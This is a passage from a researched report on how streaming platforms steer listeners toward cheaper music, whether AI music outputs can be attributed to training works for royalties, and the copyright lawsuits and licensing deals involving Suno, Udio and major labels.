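In the last case B doubles its royalty, because the subscribers who still hear it are those who most want to, but it loses three quarters of its plays. The service gains nothing from buying A at a fair price here, since A was already earning €2 and the combined profit stays at €8. A service that could generate equally good music itself could drop A instead of buying it and keep the €2, and A's musicians would get nothing.

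The result depends on how easily listeners accept a substitute. If t were 10 or more, both royalties would stay at €10, because steering would annoy subscribers too much for the threat to work. Subscribers may also ignore the recommendations and build their own playlists. In the example, royalties still fall to €4 as long as a subscriber would pay at least 54 cents to avoid that effort. If it took no effort, suppliers could charge the full €10 again. The model therefore predicts the most pressure on makers of background music and the least on artists whom people search for by name.

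Bourreau and Gaudin assume a single service that pays each supplier a separate rate per play. Spotify mostly pays from a shared pool, so there the threat of steering listeners to cheaper music works through deals that lower the cost of particular plays. In an early deal of this kind, in 2014, Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, accepted lower royalties from the American online radio service Pandora in return for more plays. The more Pandora steered listeners toward Merlin's recordings, the lower its effective rate became. Pandora's own experiments suggested that listeners didn't mind much, since biasing the music toward or away from particular labels hardly changed how long they listened.

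### Effects on quality, promotion and the next contract

Later models include how suppliers respond to a service like this one. *Not as Good as It Used to Be* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2024) models two suppliers that can spend money to improve their music and can also sell it directly to listeners. Better music commands a higher royalty, so the service steers listeners toward the cheaper, worse music. A label that pays for a string section and raises its royalty to cover the cost therefore loses some of the plays that would have paid for the strings. When nothing limits this bias, neither supplier has any reason to invest in quality.

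Steering has limits, because subscribers may leave if the music gets too bad and the better supplier can withdraw its music and sell directly to fans. Withdrawing is a weaker threat for suppliers who get much of their audience from the service, so a label with established stars can resist more steering than an unknown musician who depends on playlists. Listeners in the model agree about which music is better, which is less realistic for songs than for something like the sound quality of a recording.

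Discovery Mode, which Spotify announced in 2020, lets labels and artists choose songs for extra promotion in personalized listening in exchange for a lower royalty on those plays. Gambato and Sandrini (2025), in *Dance to My Tune!*, find that it can help a small label that would otherwise get little exposure, but can hurt a label that Spotify already favors because its music is cheap. Suppose a favored label gets 60 of every 100 playlist plays, at €1 each. If a rival joined Discovery Mode and became the cheaper supplier, the label might drop to 40 plays and earn €40. To avoid that risk, the label joins too, keeping its 60 plays at a 20% discount and earning €48. Spotify keeps the other €12, which the label would have earned if neither had joined.

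Whether small labels gain therefore depends on whether Spotify already favored them before 2020. Gambato and Sandrini think it probably did, which makes the worse outcome more likely.

Drugov and Jeon (2026), in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, show that a platform can gain by steering users to its own content even when it pays outside suppliers a fixed fee, so that extra plays cost it nothing. Netflix pays this way for films and series from outside studios. The platform gains because it will have to negotiate again. In the paper's model, a platform and an outside supplier bargain over a fixed fee in each of two periods. Users don't know at first which content suits them, so they learn from what the platform recommends. If it recommends its own content more often than it should, more users come to believe they prefer it. They would then pay more for a service without the supplier's content,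 which improves the platform's outside option in the next negotiation.

For example, suppose subscribers would pay €100 for a service with both the supplier's content and the platform's own, and €60 for one with only the platform's. The supplier adds €40, and an equal split gives it €20. If a year of biased recommendations raises what subscribers would pay for the platform's content alone to €80, the supplier adds only €20 and gets €10. The biased recommendations cost the platform nothing that year, because subscribers have already paid.

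Drugov and Jeon also find an opposing incentive to favor outside content. Users pay more when they expect to enjoy the full catalog, and if the outside content is better, the platform can raise that expectation by recommending it too often. The more of the gains from a deal the platform keeps, the more it cares about the value of the whole catalog, and the less attractive it finds favoring its own content. If 30% of users were better suited to the platform's own content and 70% to the supplier's, the platform would favor its own unless it kept more than about 71% of the gains. If both kinds of content were equally good, it would favor its own whenever the supplier had any bargaining power.

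By this reasoning, a mood playlist of in-house music could benefit a platform even if it saved nothing in royalties, because it would get subscribers used to doing without the labels' music. This prediction comes from Drugov and Jeon's model of a Netflix-like service, and they do not test it on music.

### Did Spotify favor cheaper music on New Music Friday?

Pelly could read Spotify's messages but could not check whether its editors passed over music that listeners would have preferred. This is hard to measure, since editors may place a song high on a playlist either because they favor its label or because they correctly expect it to be a hit.

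Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, avoid this problem by looking at how songs performed after editors ranked them. In 2017, Spotify's editors chose and ranked 50 new songs a week for each country's New Music Friday playlist, and each song kept its rank for seven days. If editors ranked songs only by expected popularity, independent and major-label songs at the same rank should later attract about the same number of streams on average. If the independent songs regularly did worse, editors had ranked them higher than their appeal justified.

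The study covers 14,747 entries in the top 20 places across 26 countries between April and December 2017. Independent songs later drew fewer streams than major-label songs in the same place on the list, by about twice the difference between neighboring places. Editors ranked independent songs as if each stream were worth 40% to 45% more than a major-label stream, so an independent song likely to get 100,000 streams would have ranked level with a major-label song likely to get at least 140,000. Songs by women got a smaller boost of about 1.4 places.

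Independent labels had feared that Spotify would favor the major labels' songs. The major labels together owned 18% of Spotify in 2008 and still owned about 6% in 2018, which could have given the company a reason to do so.

A more conventional method supports the independents' fear. When Aguiar and colleagues compared songs with similar tempo, key and artists' past streams, independent songs ranked about one place lower than major-label ones. They distrust this result because editors can hear qualities that the comparison leaves out. Their preferred test avoids that problem, but differences in promotion could distort it. A major label may spend more on advertising and radio promotion, so its song could overtake an equally appealing independent one even if the editors had ranked both fairly.

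To check this, Aguiar and colleagues counted only streams from a song's first week, before later promotion could build on its success. They also accounted for how many followers the song reached through other playlists. The gap remained in both cases. But a label can also start a radio or advertising campaign in the first week, and the streaming data would show only part of it, so the true boost for independent songs may be smaller than two places.

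The rankings also don't show why editors favored independent music. Aguiar and colleagues suggest that Spotify may have been responding to criticism or may have wanted to weaken the major labels before future royalty negotiations. The boost varied a good deal between countries and was largest in Norway, Finland, Britain, the United States and Spain. Differences in local editors' tastes would explain this variation more simply than a company-wide plan to save money would, although relative royalty rates may also differ by country.

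New Music Friday also differs from playlists like "Deep Sleep" because people open it to hear new songs and can easily notice a dull one. If editors were willing to bias its rankings, they probably had more freedom to do so on sleep playlists, but the study did not examine those.

### Independent labels as the cheaper supplier

Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, extended the question to 3,267 playlists of new music between 2017 and early 2020. They treat playlists as a way for Spotify to find independent songs that listeners like as much as the major labels' more expensive ones. The contracts are confidential, so they infer from industry remarks that independent music costs less. For example, the head of Universal, the largest label, has complained that services guide listeners to music that is "less expensive for the platform to license".

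The number of places on these playlists roughly doubled, to about 237,000, and most of the additional new songs came from independent labels. The playlists added nearly 2,000 new independent songs a week in early 2017 and about 4,000 a week by early 2020, while new major-label songs stayed below 1,000 a week. For every extra thousand independent songs added, about 32 more reached a Spotify playlist with at least a million followers. Independent labels' share of promotion for new songs, measured by playlist followers, rose from 38% to 55%.

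Spotify promoted independent songs more than their later success would justify, at least by the standard of the major labels' playlists. About 2.1% of the major-label songs reached Spotify's global top 200 within a year, compared with 0.14% of the independent ones, so a major-label song was over 14 times as likely to become a hit. A major-label song was also 13 times as likely as an independent one to reach a label-run playlist with at least half a million followers, but only 2.6 times as likely to reach a playlist of that size run by Spotify.

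Aguiar and colleagues allow that this might not be favoritism by Spotify. The major labels' playlists could be biased instead, and major-label songs could succeed more often for reasons other than playlists, such as advertising. Playlists run by third parties, which don't save on royalties, leaned toward independent songs even more than Spotify's did. But many of those third parties are independent labels, which have a reason to promote independent music.

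Playlists influence what people listen to, whatever the editors' reasons. Aguiar and colleagues studied days when playlist additions gave a song at least 250,000 more playlist followers. Each additional thousand followers brought about 6.6 more streams a day, and removal from playlists reduced streams by about as much. A playlist with a million followers would therefore bring a song about 2.4 million streams in a year. At the $3 to $5 per thousand streams that Spotify reportedly paid around 2020, those streams would earn the rightsholders $7,200 to $12,000, several times what the ambient musician earned from all his tracks.

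The estimate comes from songs in the global top 200, so it may not apply well to mood playlists. People may leave those running for hours, so each follower could bring more streams than a follower of a new pop playlist. If so, losing a place on "Deep Sleep" to PFC would cost a musician more than these figures suggest.

The share of Spotify royalties going to independent suppliers outside Merlin doubled from 13% in 2017 to 26% in 2023. Playlists explain part of the increase, but it is unclear how much, since people also find songs through search and personalized recommendations. US radio is a rough comparison, because stations do not save money by playing independent music. The major labels kept about 90% of airplay among radio's top 100 songs between 2017 and 2020. But stations also have older ties to the major labels and cannot try out thousands of unfamiliar songs without losing listeners,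 so cost is not the only difference between radio and Spotify.

The word "cheaper" thus covers two different groups of musicians. On playlists of new releases, independent labels were the cheaper suppliers, and their artists gained plays while major-label artists lost them. On ambient and jazz playlists, independent artists were the more expensive option and lost plays to PFC. A platform that wants to cut costs will favor independents only until it finds something that costs even less. Synthetic music could make independents the more expensive option, as the major labels were on playlists of new releases, but without the major labels' bargaining power. A streaming service can do without any one ambient pianist, but the US Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some music royalties, found that an on-demand service needs every major label's catalog to survive commercially.

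Neither playlist study had data on royalty rates, so neither tested Bourreau and Gaudin's main prediction. Spotify's promotion of independents could have forced the major labels to accept lower royalties, or it could have changed only whose songs people heard.

### What the missing records could show

Spotify could test for favoritism on its mood playlists using its existing records of each track's royalty rate, playlist position, and how often listeners skipped or saved it. Researchers could then run the New Music Friday test on PFC. If PFC tracks had more skips than other tracks in the same position, editors had probably favored them for reasons other than their appeal. Equal skip rates wouldn't rule out favoritism, because sleeping listeners don't skip tracks. Editors could choose every track by cost without it showing in listeners' behavior.

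Price changes would be more revealing. If a production company renewed its contract at a lower rate and its tracks moved up the playlists the next month, although people skipped them as often as before, cost would be the most likely explanation. Spotify could also run an experiment by hiding the PFC column from a randomly chosen half of its editors for a few months. Any difference between the two groups' playlists would come from seeing the column.

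Researchers would need contracts from before and after 2017 to test whether steering weakens artists. They could compare the royalty rates that labels accepted in ambient music, where PFC spread, with those in heavy metal, where it presumably did not. If Bourreau and Gaudin are right, rates for ambient music should have fallen even for labels that stayed on the playlists. If plays fell but rates did not, that would suggest PFC had only replaced other music.

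Measuring library composers' income would require production companies' accounts, including how many tracks they commissioned each year, the fee for each and any royalties they shared. Accounts from before 2017 would show what composers earned before PFC, and those from after the first popular song generators appeared would show whether AI has pushed down fees or the number of commissions. Both figures are needed because a company could keep paying $1,700 while hiring half as many composers.

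Outside researchers can do some of this without Spotify's help. They could match artist names to a collecting society's records, as Dagens Nyheter did, then add up each songwriter's streams. They would miss composers who work for Epidemic Sound, since the company does not hire members of the societies that collect songwriters' performance royalties.

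## Can an AI output be traced to the works it learned from?

Researchers can often identify works that influenced an AI output, but they cannot yet measure each work's contribution well enough to base a royalty on it. The best methods clearly beat chance on small music and image models. But in *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested two of these methods on 22 artists' catalogs and found that the estimates were precise enough to make a royalty better than a fixed fee for at most one catalog.

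Attribution estimates how much each training work contributed to a model or an output. These estimates are one way to divide the license fees that creators want from AI companies.

### What a royalty requires

A royalty system needs a number for each work or owner, such as 2% of the fee for a given song. Retraining the model on the same works should give roughly the same number, and owners and developers shouldn't be able to manipulate it. It also has to be cheap to compute, because a generated song may earn the developer only a cent or two.

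The most direct way to find a work's contribution is to train the model again without it. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, define the contribution as

log-probability of generating the song − log-probability after retraining without the work

A positive number means that the work helped the model produce the song. Calculating this number for every work is impractical, since a model that learned from 115,000 tracks would have to be retrained 115,000 times, so practical methods estimate it. Researchers check the estimates by leaving out random groups of works, retraining, and seeing whether the method predicted the change.

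### Do similar works contribute more?

The simplest method looks for training works that resemble the output. Software converts each recording into a list of numbers that describes how it sounds, then ranks the recordings by how close they are to the generated song. This needs no access to the AI model.

How closely a training work resembles an output is a poor guide to how much it contributed. Deng and colleagues tested this with a model that writes melodies and chords, trained on 28,000 excerpts from pop songs. Three similarity measures had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the results of retraining, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Human listeners who rated pairs of pieces broadly agreed with the software, so the low correlations weren't simply due to it misjudging resemblance.

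Similarity identified the few most influential excerpts but missed others that mattered. When Deng and colleagues removed excerpts with high estimated influence but low similarity and retrained the model, it became less likely to generate the song. Under a similarity royalty, the owners of these "hidden influencers" would get nothing, while a guitarist who sounded like the output could be paid even if the model had learned the style from others.

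In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested similarity software on the easier task of finding recordings that a model had just learned from. They further trained three existing music models on one to six clips of a particular melody, instrument, musician or genre, producing 648 versions. Each version generated new music, and the software used it to search for the training clips among 228,000 unrelated ones.

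The best of four programs ranked about 40% of the correct clips in its top ten, far more than chance. The four programs averaged 47% for instruments, 31% for musicians, 24% for melodies and 10% for genres. When Yu and Liu used six clips instead of three, the average fell from 31% to 21%, even after they had trained the software to match outputs to sources. Commercial models learn from far more recordings. The test also leaves out what the models learned before they were trained on the extra clips, so even a perfect score would leave some of the credit unassigned.

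### Estimating influence from inside the model

Influence methods use the model itself. During training, each work shifts the model's internal settings in the direction that makes the model better at reproducing that work. An influence method calculates this shift for every training work, along with the shift that would make the generated song more likely. If the two point the same way, the work probably helped produce the song. TRAK and LoGra, two widely used methods, compress these calculations to make them practical. These methods require the model and its training data, so outsiders usually cannot run them without the developer's help.

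On the pop-song model, TRAK's estimates had a correlation of 0.37 with retraining and LoGra's had 0.41. On a model trained on classical piano, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.35. Both methods did much better than similarity, but even 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the rankings. The test also checks predictions about removing whole groups of excerpts, and estimates for a single song may be less accurate.

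Other influence methods do worse. In *ARIA* (2026), Han, Panahi and Tatar compare four of them on the same kind of piano model. Estimates from a version of TRAK had a correlation of 0.32 with the results of retraining, while those from the other three had correlations between 0.09 and 0.15.

Han and colleagues also studied a model that generates audio recordings. The retraining test would have cost too much for this model, so they checked whether the ranking of training works by influence changed from one output to the next. Some methods gave almost the same ranking every time. A royalty based on such scores would pay the same musicians for a jazz ballad as for a metal song, so it would work like a fixed fee but with extra computing costs. Han and colleagues also object that a single score per work doesn't show whether the influence was in melody, harmony or rhythm, which courts consider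 separately in copyright cases.

### Sony's work on unlearning

Attribution by unlearning reverses the retraining experiment, which removes each training work in turn. Researchers make a copy of the model "forget" the generated song, then measure which training works the copy has become worse at reproducing. This takes one round of forgetting per output. The method assumes that if forgetting the output makes the model worse at reproducing a work, then removing that work from the training data would have changed the output.

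Researchers at Sony AI applied the idea to music in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025). Their model was trained on 115,000 tracks, according to Sony AI's *Protecting Creator's Rights in the Age of AI* (2025). In early 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Sony's technology could calculate what percentage of an AI output came from particular human works. Music In Africa's *Sony unveils AI tool aimed at detecting use of copyrighted works* reports that the tool uses the training data if the AI developer cooperates and otherwise makes an estimate. Unlearning requires access to the model, so the estimate presumably relies on resemblance and has that method's weaknesses.

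Complete Music Update (2026) called the gap between the Nikkei headline and the research "fairly big". Sony described the work as exploratory and had not announced a commercial launch, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)*.

A later Sony paper, *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger reason for caution. It develops a better unlearning method and compares it with older ones on three collections of small images. For each of 20 generated pictures, the researchers removed the 2% of training pictures that a method ranked as most influential. They then retrained the model from scratch and generated the 20 pictures again from the same random starting points. If the method had found the right training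 pictures, the new versions should differ more from the originals than if random pictures had been removed.

With the new method they did so in about 90%, 84% and 76% of comparisons on the three collections, where 50% is chance. The best established influence method reached 79%, 76% and 72%. The unlearning technique that Choi and colleagues had adapted for music reached only 51% to 55%. It might do better on music, and Serrà and colleagues tuned its settings on just one collection, but the result still makes it hard to rely on the percentages that Nikkei described.

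Serrà and colleagues' method is an advance, but their test shows only that the top-ranked pictures mattered. Setting royalties also requires knowing whether a work with twice the score contributed twice as much.

### Shapley shares

Even exact retraining can lead to the wrong payments when works overlap. Suppose two labels own nearly identical recordings. Removing only one label's recordings barely changes the output, because the model can learn the same things from the other's. Both labels would then be paid almost nothing, even if a generated song depends on what their recordings share.

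*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing royalties by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each copyright owner adds over every order in which the owners could have joined. The method starts with a model trained only on public-domain works, then measures how much more likely the output becomes when the training data also includes a given combination of owners' works.

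In a made-up example, adding label A's catalog alone is worth 6 points, adding label B's alone is worth 4, and adding both is worth 8 because the catalogs overlap.

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 2 |
| B, then A | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

Under the Shapley value, A gets 5 of the 8 points, or 62.5% of the royalties, and B gets 37.5%. Removing one label at a time would credit A with 4 points and B with 2, leaving 2 points unassigned. If the catalogs were identical and worth 8 points either alone or together, the removal method would give both labels zero, while the Shapley value would give them 4 each.

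Shapley's rule is the only one under which the owners' credit adds up to the total, owners who contribute equally get equal credit, an owner who adds nothing gets nothing, and credit for several outputs is the sum of the credit for each.

Wang and colleagues also use the rule to set the developer's share by counting the developer as a participant without whom the catalogs are worth nothing. In the example, the developer would keep about 54% of a €10 fee, leaving €2.86 for A and €1.72 for B.

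To test the proposal, Wang and colleagues trained an image model on a large art collection that excluded Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then added the four painters' works in different combinations. When a picture was in one painter's style, that painter received the largest share of the credit. When it mixed styles, the credit was divided among the painters it drew on. In another test, on pictures of aquarium fish, aquarium fish received the most credit, followed by other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture, as expected. These results show that the shares are sensible, but not that the exact percentages are right.

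When Wang and colleagues asked for a Coca-Cola logo from a model whose four paid copyright owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, the owners' shares came out nearly equal. The researchers consider this sensible, since none of the four has a special claim. But it also shows a flaw in paying by share, because the four would divide the whole fund for that logo even if they had contributed almost nothing to it.

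Cost limits the method to a few owners because each additional owner doubles the number of model versions required. Two owners require four versions, including one trained on neither catalog, and twenty would require more than a million. Approximations can reduce the cost, and a developer could calculate shares for a sample of outputs and apply the averages to the rest. Wang and colleagues think the system would work best with "a handful of owners".

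### Turning scores into payments

Deng and colleagues propose a royalty modeled on Content ID, YouTube's system for finding music in videos and directing the videos' revenue to its owners. An AI music service would pool its revenue, give each generated song a share based on its plays or licenses, and divide that share among the training works that influenced the song. They prefer this royalty to a one-time license because creators' income would grow with the service's revenue.

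Influence scores alone don't determine how to divide the money. Deng and colleagues simulated royalties for 500 generated songs under three payout rules, using the same scores each time. If only the most influential training excerpt for each song earned money, the top 1% of excerpts would collect 60% of the royalties. If the 500 most influential excerpts for each song shared equally, the top 1% would collect 2.6%. If those 500 were paid by rank, with first place earning twice as much as second and three times as much as third, the top 1% would collect 10.8%. Whoever chooses the payout rule therefore affects a musician's income about as much as whoever designs the attribution method.

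### How owners and developers could cheat

Owners can gain by splitting or copying their works. In the example, label B could register a second copy of its catalog under another name. The model would learn nothing new from the copy, but B would get another place in the order of joining. B's two names would together receive 41.7% of the royalties instead of 37.5%. With ten copies, B would receive almost 48%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that an owner might pad a catalog with AI-generated images. A training royalty could reward the same kind of flooding that dilutes streaming pools.

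Treating all of an owner's works as a single catalog would remove the gain from copying, since a second copy in the same catalog adds nothing. But the payer would have to check who really owns each catalog, just as streaming services have to look for one person behind thousands of accounts.

Developers have the opposite incentive, because lower scores save them money. In *FU-AUTHOR* (2026), Keating, Torp and colleagues show that further training of a kind developers already do can shift credit from paid authors to free works. The authors' share under TRAK fell from 72 cents of each dollar to 26 cents in the most extreme case, while the text still resembled their books. Under LoGra it fell to 60 cents. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting the authors' text, and the experiment used a tiny model trained on 20 books. But independent auditing alone would not prevent this, because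 the developer did not need to tamper with the scores or know how the auditor calculated them.

### Tiny shares and whole catalogs

If a model learned equally from 115,000 tracks, each track's share would be less than a thousandth of a percent. Shares that small raise the penny problem again, and measurement errors can easily exceed them. An error of one hundredth of a percentage point would be more than ten times the share itself.

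The usual reply is to base payments on catalogs instead of single works. A catalog has a larger effect on the model, and measuring that effect takes far fewer retraining runs. Zhang and colleagues trained a music model on 22 artists' catalogs, then trained 22 more versions that each left out one artist. This let them measure each catalog's real effect on 200 generated pieces and compare it with the estimates of two influence methods.

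The methods ranked the catalogs about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand. That difference wouldn't matter if the scores were used only to divide a fixed pool, because a common scale factor would cancel out. Errors of direction would still matter, and for six of the 22 artists under one method and three under the other, higher scores went with lower real contributions. Only one artist, a classical musician with 31 tracks, qualified for a royalty under any setting. That result came from one method, and the other gave what appears to be the same catalog a score with the opposite sign. In a second test, on 100 artists and a model that generates notes instead of audio, no artist qualified.

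To decide when a royalty makes sense, Zhang and colleagues balance two aims. Payment should follow contribution, but musicians dislike income that swings with measurement errors. Their rule is

royalty rate = informativeness ÷ risk aversion

Informativeness runs from 0, when the score is unrelated to the real contribution, to 1, when it tracks the contribution perfectly. For the typical artist in the audio test, the errors varied about twenty times as much as the real contributions, so informativeness was about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, the artist would get a royalty of about 2.4% of the revenue credited to the catalog, plus a fixed fee. If the errors and the real contributions varied equally, the royalty would be 25%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the signal would have to be 25 to 40 times stronger to close half of the gap between current methods and perfect attribution.

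The rule assumes that someone wants pay to reflect contribution. In the same model, a developer that cares only about profit always chooses the fixed fee, because with royalties it would have to compensate musicians for the risk. Better attribution would therefore make royalties more practical without giving developers a reason to offer them. The pressure to do so would have to come from owners, auditors or the law.

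### What commercial services claim

Several startups already sell attribution technology. Musical AI raised $4.5 million in January 2026 and describes its technology as "calculating each input's actual contribution to a generative model's output", according to *Dream machine* (2026). Sureel says it creates an "AI DNA" for individual musical works, Billboard Philippines reports. Such companies aim to link an output to the works that caused it, which is a stronger claim than saying the output resembles those works, according to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*.

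Neither company appears to have published a comparison of its scores with retrained models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the scores are more accurate than those from the methods Zhang and colleagues tested. On July 29, 2026, IMPEL and IMPF, two organizations of independent music publishers, announced a joint trial of Sureel's technology (IMPF, 2026). Publishers will use selected works in a closed environment to see how the technology detects and measures their use. Music Week reports that the trial should also help them negotiate licenses. A trial like this could show whether the service finds songs that publishers know a model was trained on, but checking the percentages would also require retraining the model without those songs.

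Sureel's independence is another concern. Warner Music announced on June 10, 2026 that it had agreed to buy the company (Wieduwilt, 2026, *Warner Music buys Sureel AI*). Warner also licenses music to Suno and Udio. If those services used Sureel to divide royalties, Warner would own both a catalog competing for the money and the company measuring its share. Warner's announcement did not explain how payments would work or whether they would cover artists outside Warner (zinstrel, *With Sureel, Warner Completes Its AI Music Stack*). A collecting society or public auditor could check the scores if it had access to the AI models.

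### Which payments need attribution

Many ways of paying creators for AI use don't require anyone to trace an output.

| Payment | What the payer must know | Needs attribution? |
|---|---|---|
| One-time fee for training on a catalog | Which works the developer used | No |
| Share of the developer's revenue, divided equally or by catalog size | Which works the developer used, and who owns them | No |
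| Share of the developer's revenue, divided by plays on streaming services | Works used, owners and play counts | No |
| Fee for a remix or cover of a song the user chooses | Which song the user chose | No |
| Fee when an output copies a recording or melody | Whether the two match | No, matching software is enough |
| Larger payments for catalogs that improve the model more | Each catalog's effect on the model as a whole | Yes, for catalogs |
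| Royalty on each output according to influence | Each work's or owner's contribution to that output | Yes, for every output |

The remix tool Spotify is developing belongs in the fourth row, because the subscriber picks the song and Spotify only has to record the choice. Collecting societies that favor attribution, including Sweden's STIM, are asking for something closer to the last row, which current methods support least.

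Deng and colleagues' main argument for royalties is that creators should share in an AI company's growth. A fixed percentage of revenue would achieve that without attribution. If a developer paid 20% of its revenue into a pool and revenue rose from €10 million to €100 million, the pool would grow from €2 million to €20 million, however the owners divided it. Attribution would allow the pool to be divided by contribution, so that a musician whose recordings taught the model a lot earned more than one whose recordings made little difference.

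Even an accurate score would not show that the musician is owed anything. "Attribution scores alone do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation", according to *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents another attribution method. If a court found that a song generator had lawfully learned a musician's general style, only a contract or a new law would entitle the musician to payment.

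## Does licensing money reach the people who made the work?

Some licensing money reaches the people who made the work. Stock libraries pay photographers, usually small amounts, when AI companies train on their pictures, and a Swedish collecting society sells AI companies a license whose fees go to songwriters and publishers. Record labels now collect money from AI music companies, but they have disclosed little about how they divide it. The union for session musicians, whom labels hire for individual recordings, alleges that its members have received nothing.

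### When an AI company has to pay

An AI company has little reason to buy a license unless training without one could cost it more. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 30% chance of losing a lawsuit over a label's catalog and expects to owe $10 million if it loses. A license that removes the risk is worth $3 million to it. If a ruling against another developer raises that chance to 70%, the same license is worth $7 million.

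In the United States, the risk depends mainly on fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. They are more likely to excuse "transformative" copying, which serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, but he suggested an argument that might win future cases. Under his market dilution theory, a model trained on books can harm their authors even if it never repeats a sentence, because it lets people produce so many competing books that the originals sell less. He thought the risk was greater for typical romance and spy novels than for the work of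 famous authors. Meta won because the plaintiffs offered almost no evidence that dilution was hurting them.

Chhabria rejected two other claims of harm. Llama could not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books, so people could not use it to read them for free. The plaintiffs also said that Meta had deprived them of license fees, an argument he considered circular because Meta owes a fee only if its copying is not fair use.

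Other judges disagree with parts of this. Two days earlier, in a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup had dismissed the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors. He ruled that the training was fair use but the company's library of pirated books was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book before legal fees.

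Copyright owners won a more important ruling in September 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld a decision against Ross Intelligence (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build a rival search tool. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) explains that the trial judge had counted harm to Thomson Reuters' market for AI training data. This reasoning is close to the lost-fee argument that Chhabria rejected.

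The Ross decision may not help musicians much. Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool was not generative, learned from legal summaries with little creative content, and competed directly with Westlaw. The appeals judges also filed their opinion under seal, so their reasons were not public when they announced the result.

Licensing deals may change how courts treat unlicensed training. *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that Reservoir, a music publisher that sued Suno in October 2026, cites Suno's agreements with Warner Music, BMG and Believe as proof that a market for training licenses exists. If judges accept this argument, each license Suno buys will make its earlier unlicensed training harder to defend. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the deals would prove little, because a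 company may buy a license only to avoid a lawsuit.

### The cases against Suno and Udio

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Warner has since settled with both companies, and Universal has settled with Udio. Sony is still suing both, and Universal is still suing Suno.

The first case against Suno covers 560 recordings. The labels named so few because Suno would not say what it had trained on. After gaining access to its training data, they tried to add 61,026 more works, but in August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused and suggested a separate case. They filed one over 60,202 recordings on September 18, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases.

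The number of recordings matters because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work. At that maximum, the first case would cost Suno $84 million and the second about $9 billion. A court could award far less, but the second case gives the labels a much stronger position in any settlement talks.

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube, but argues that its use was fair and that the labels are misusing their copyrights. The labels also accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's download protection. That claim concerns how Suno obtained the recordings, so it could succeed even if the training was fair use. In New York, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony pursue a similar claim against Udio in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal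 Bid* (2026).

On October 30 Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno argues that the first case may also settle whether the labels' dilution theory holds. Motions for a ruling without a trial are due on June 22, 2027, so a fair use ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year.

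The labels will need better evidence of dilution than they have cited so far. In their second complaint, they cite Deezer's finding that AI tracks make up more than half of its daily uploads. Suno can reply that these tracks get few genuine plays on Deezer, so musicians have lost almost nothing. Book authors might have a stronger case, since launch revenue for self-published novels without AI text fell in most genres between 2023 and 2025.

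German courts do not apply fair use, and in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the rights of songwriters represented by GEMA, the German collecting society, because its models had memorized their lyrics. On July 31, 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). GEMA represents songwriters and publishers, so any resulting license would pay for songs rather than recordings. Collecting societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued Suno.

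### What the labels agreed to

Universal and Udio settled in October 2025 and agreed to build a licensed music service. Warner settled with Udio the next month and with Suno days later. Suno then made a deal with BMG, a German music company, and another on September 8, 2026 with Believe, a French distributor for independent artists and labels.

| Deal | Who agreed to it | Announced benefits for creators | Main facts not disclosed |
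|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Udio | Universal; artists opt in to the planned remix app | Universal says its AI deals ensure that artists and songwriters are compensated | Settlement sum, fees, artists' share, recordings used for training |
| Warner and Udio | Warner; artists opt in to the planned remix app | New revenue for artists and songwriters | The same |
| Warner and Suno | Warner; artists control certain uses of their voices and songs | Compensation and control | The same |
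| BMG and Believe with Suno | The companies; the launch coverage does not mention individual consent | New revenue opportunities across the music business | Fees, creators' share, recordings used for training |

On September 9, 2026, Suno launched v6, a set of models developed with Warner, BMG and Believe, and retired its older models. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, says the company trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and user data, and that none of the data came from Universal or Sony. The user data records which of the two versions Suno makes of every song the user prefers, and doesn't include uploads.

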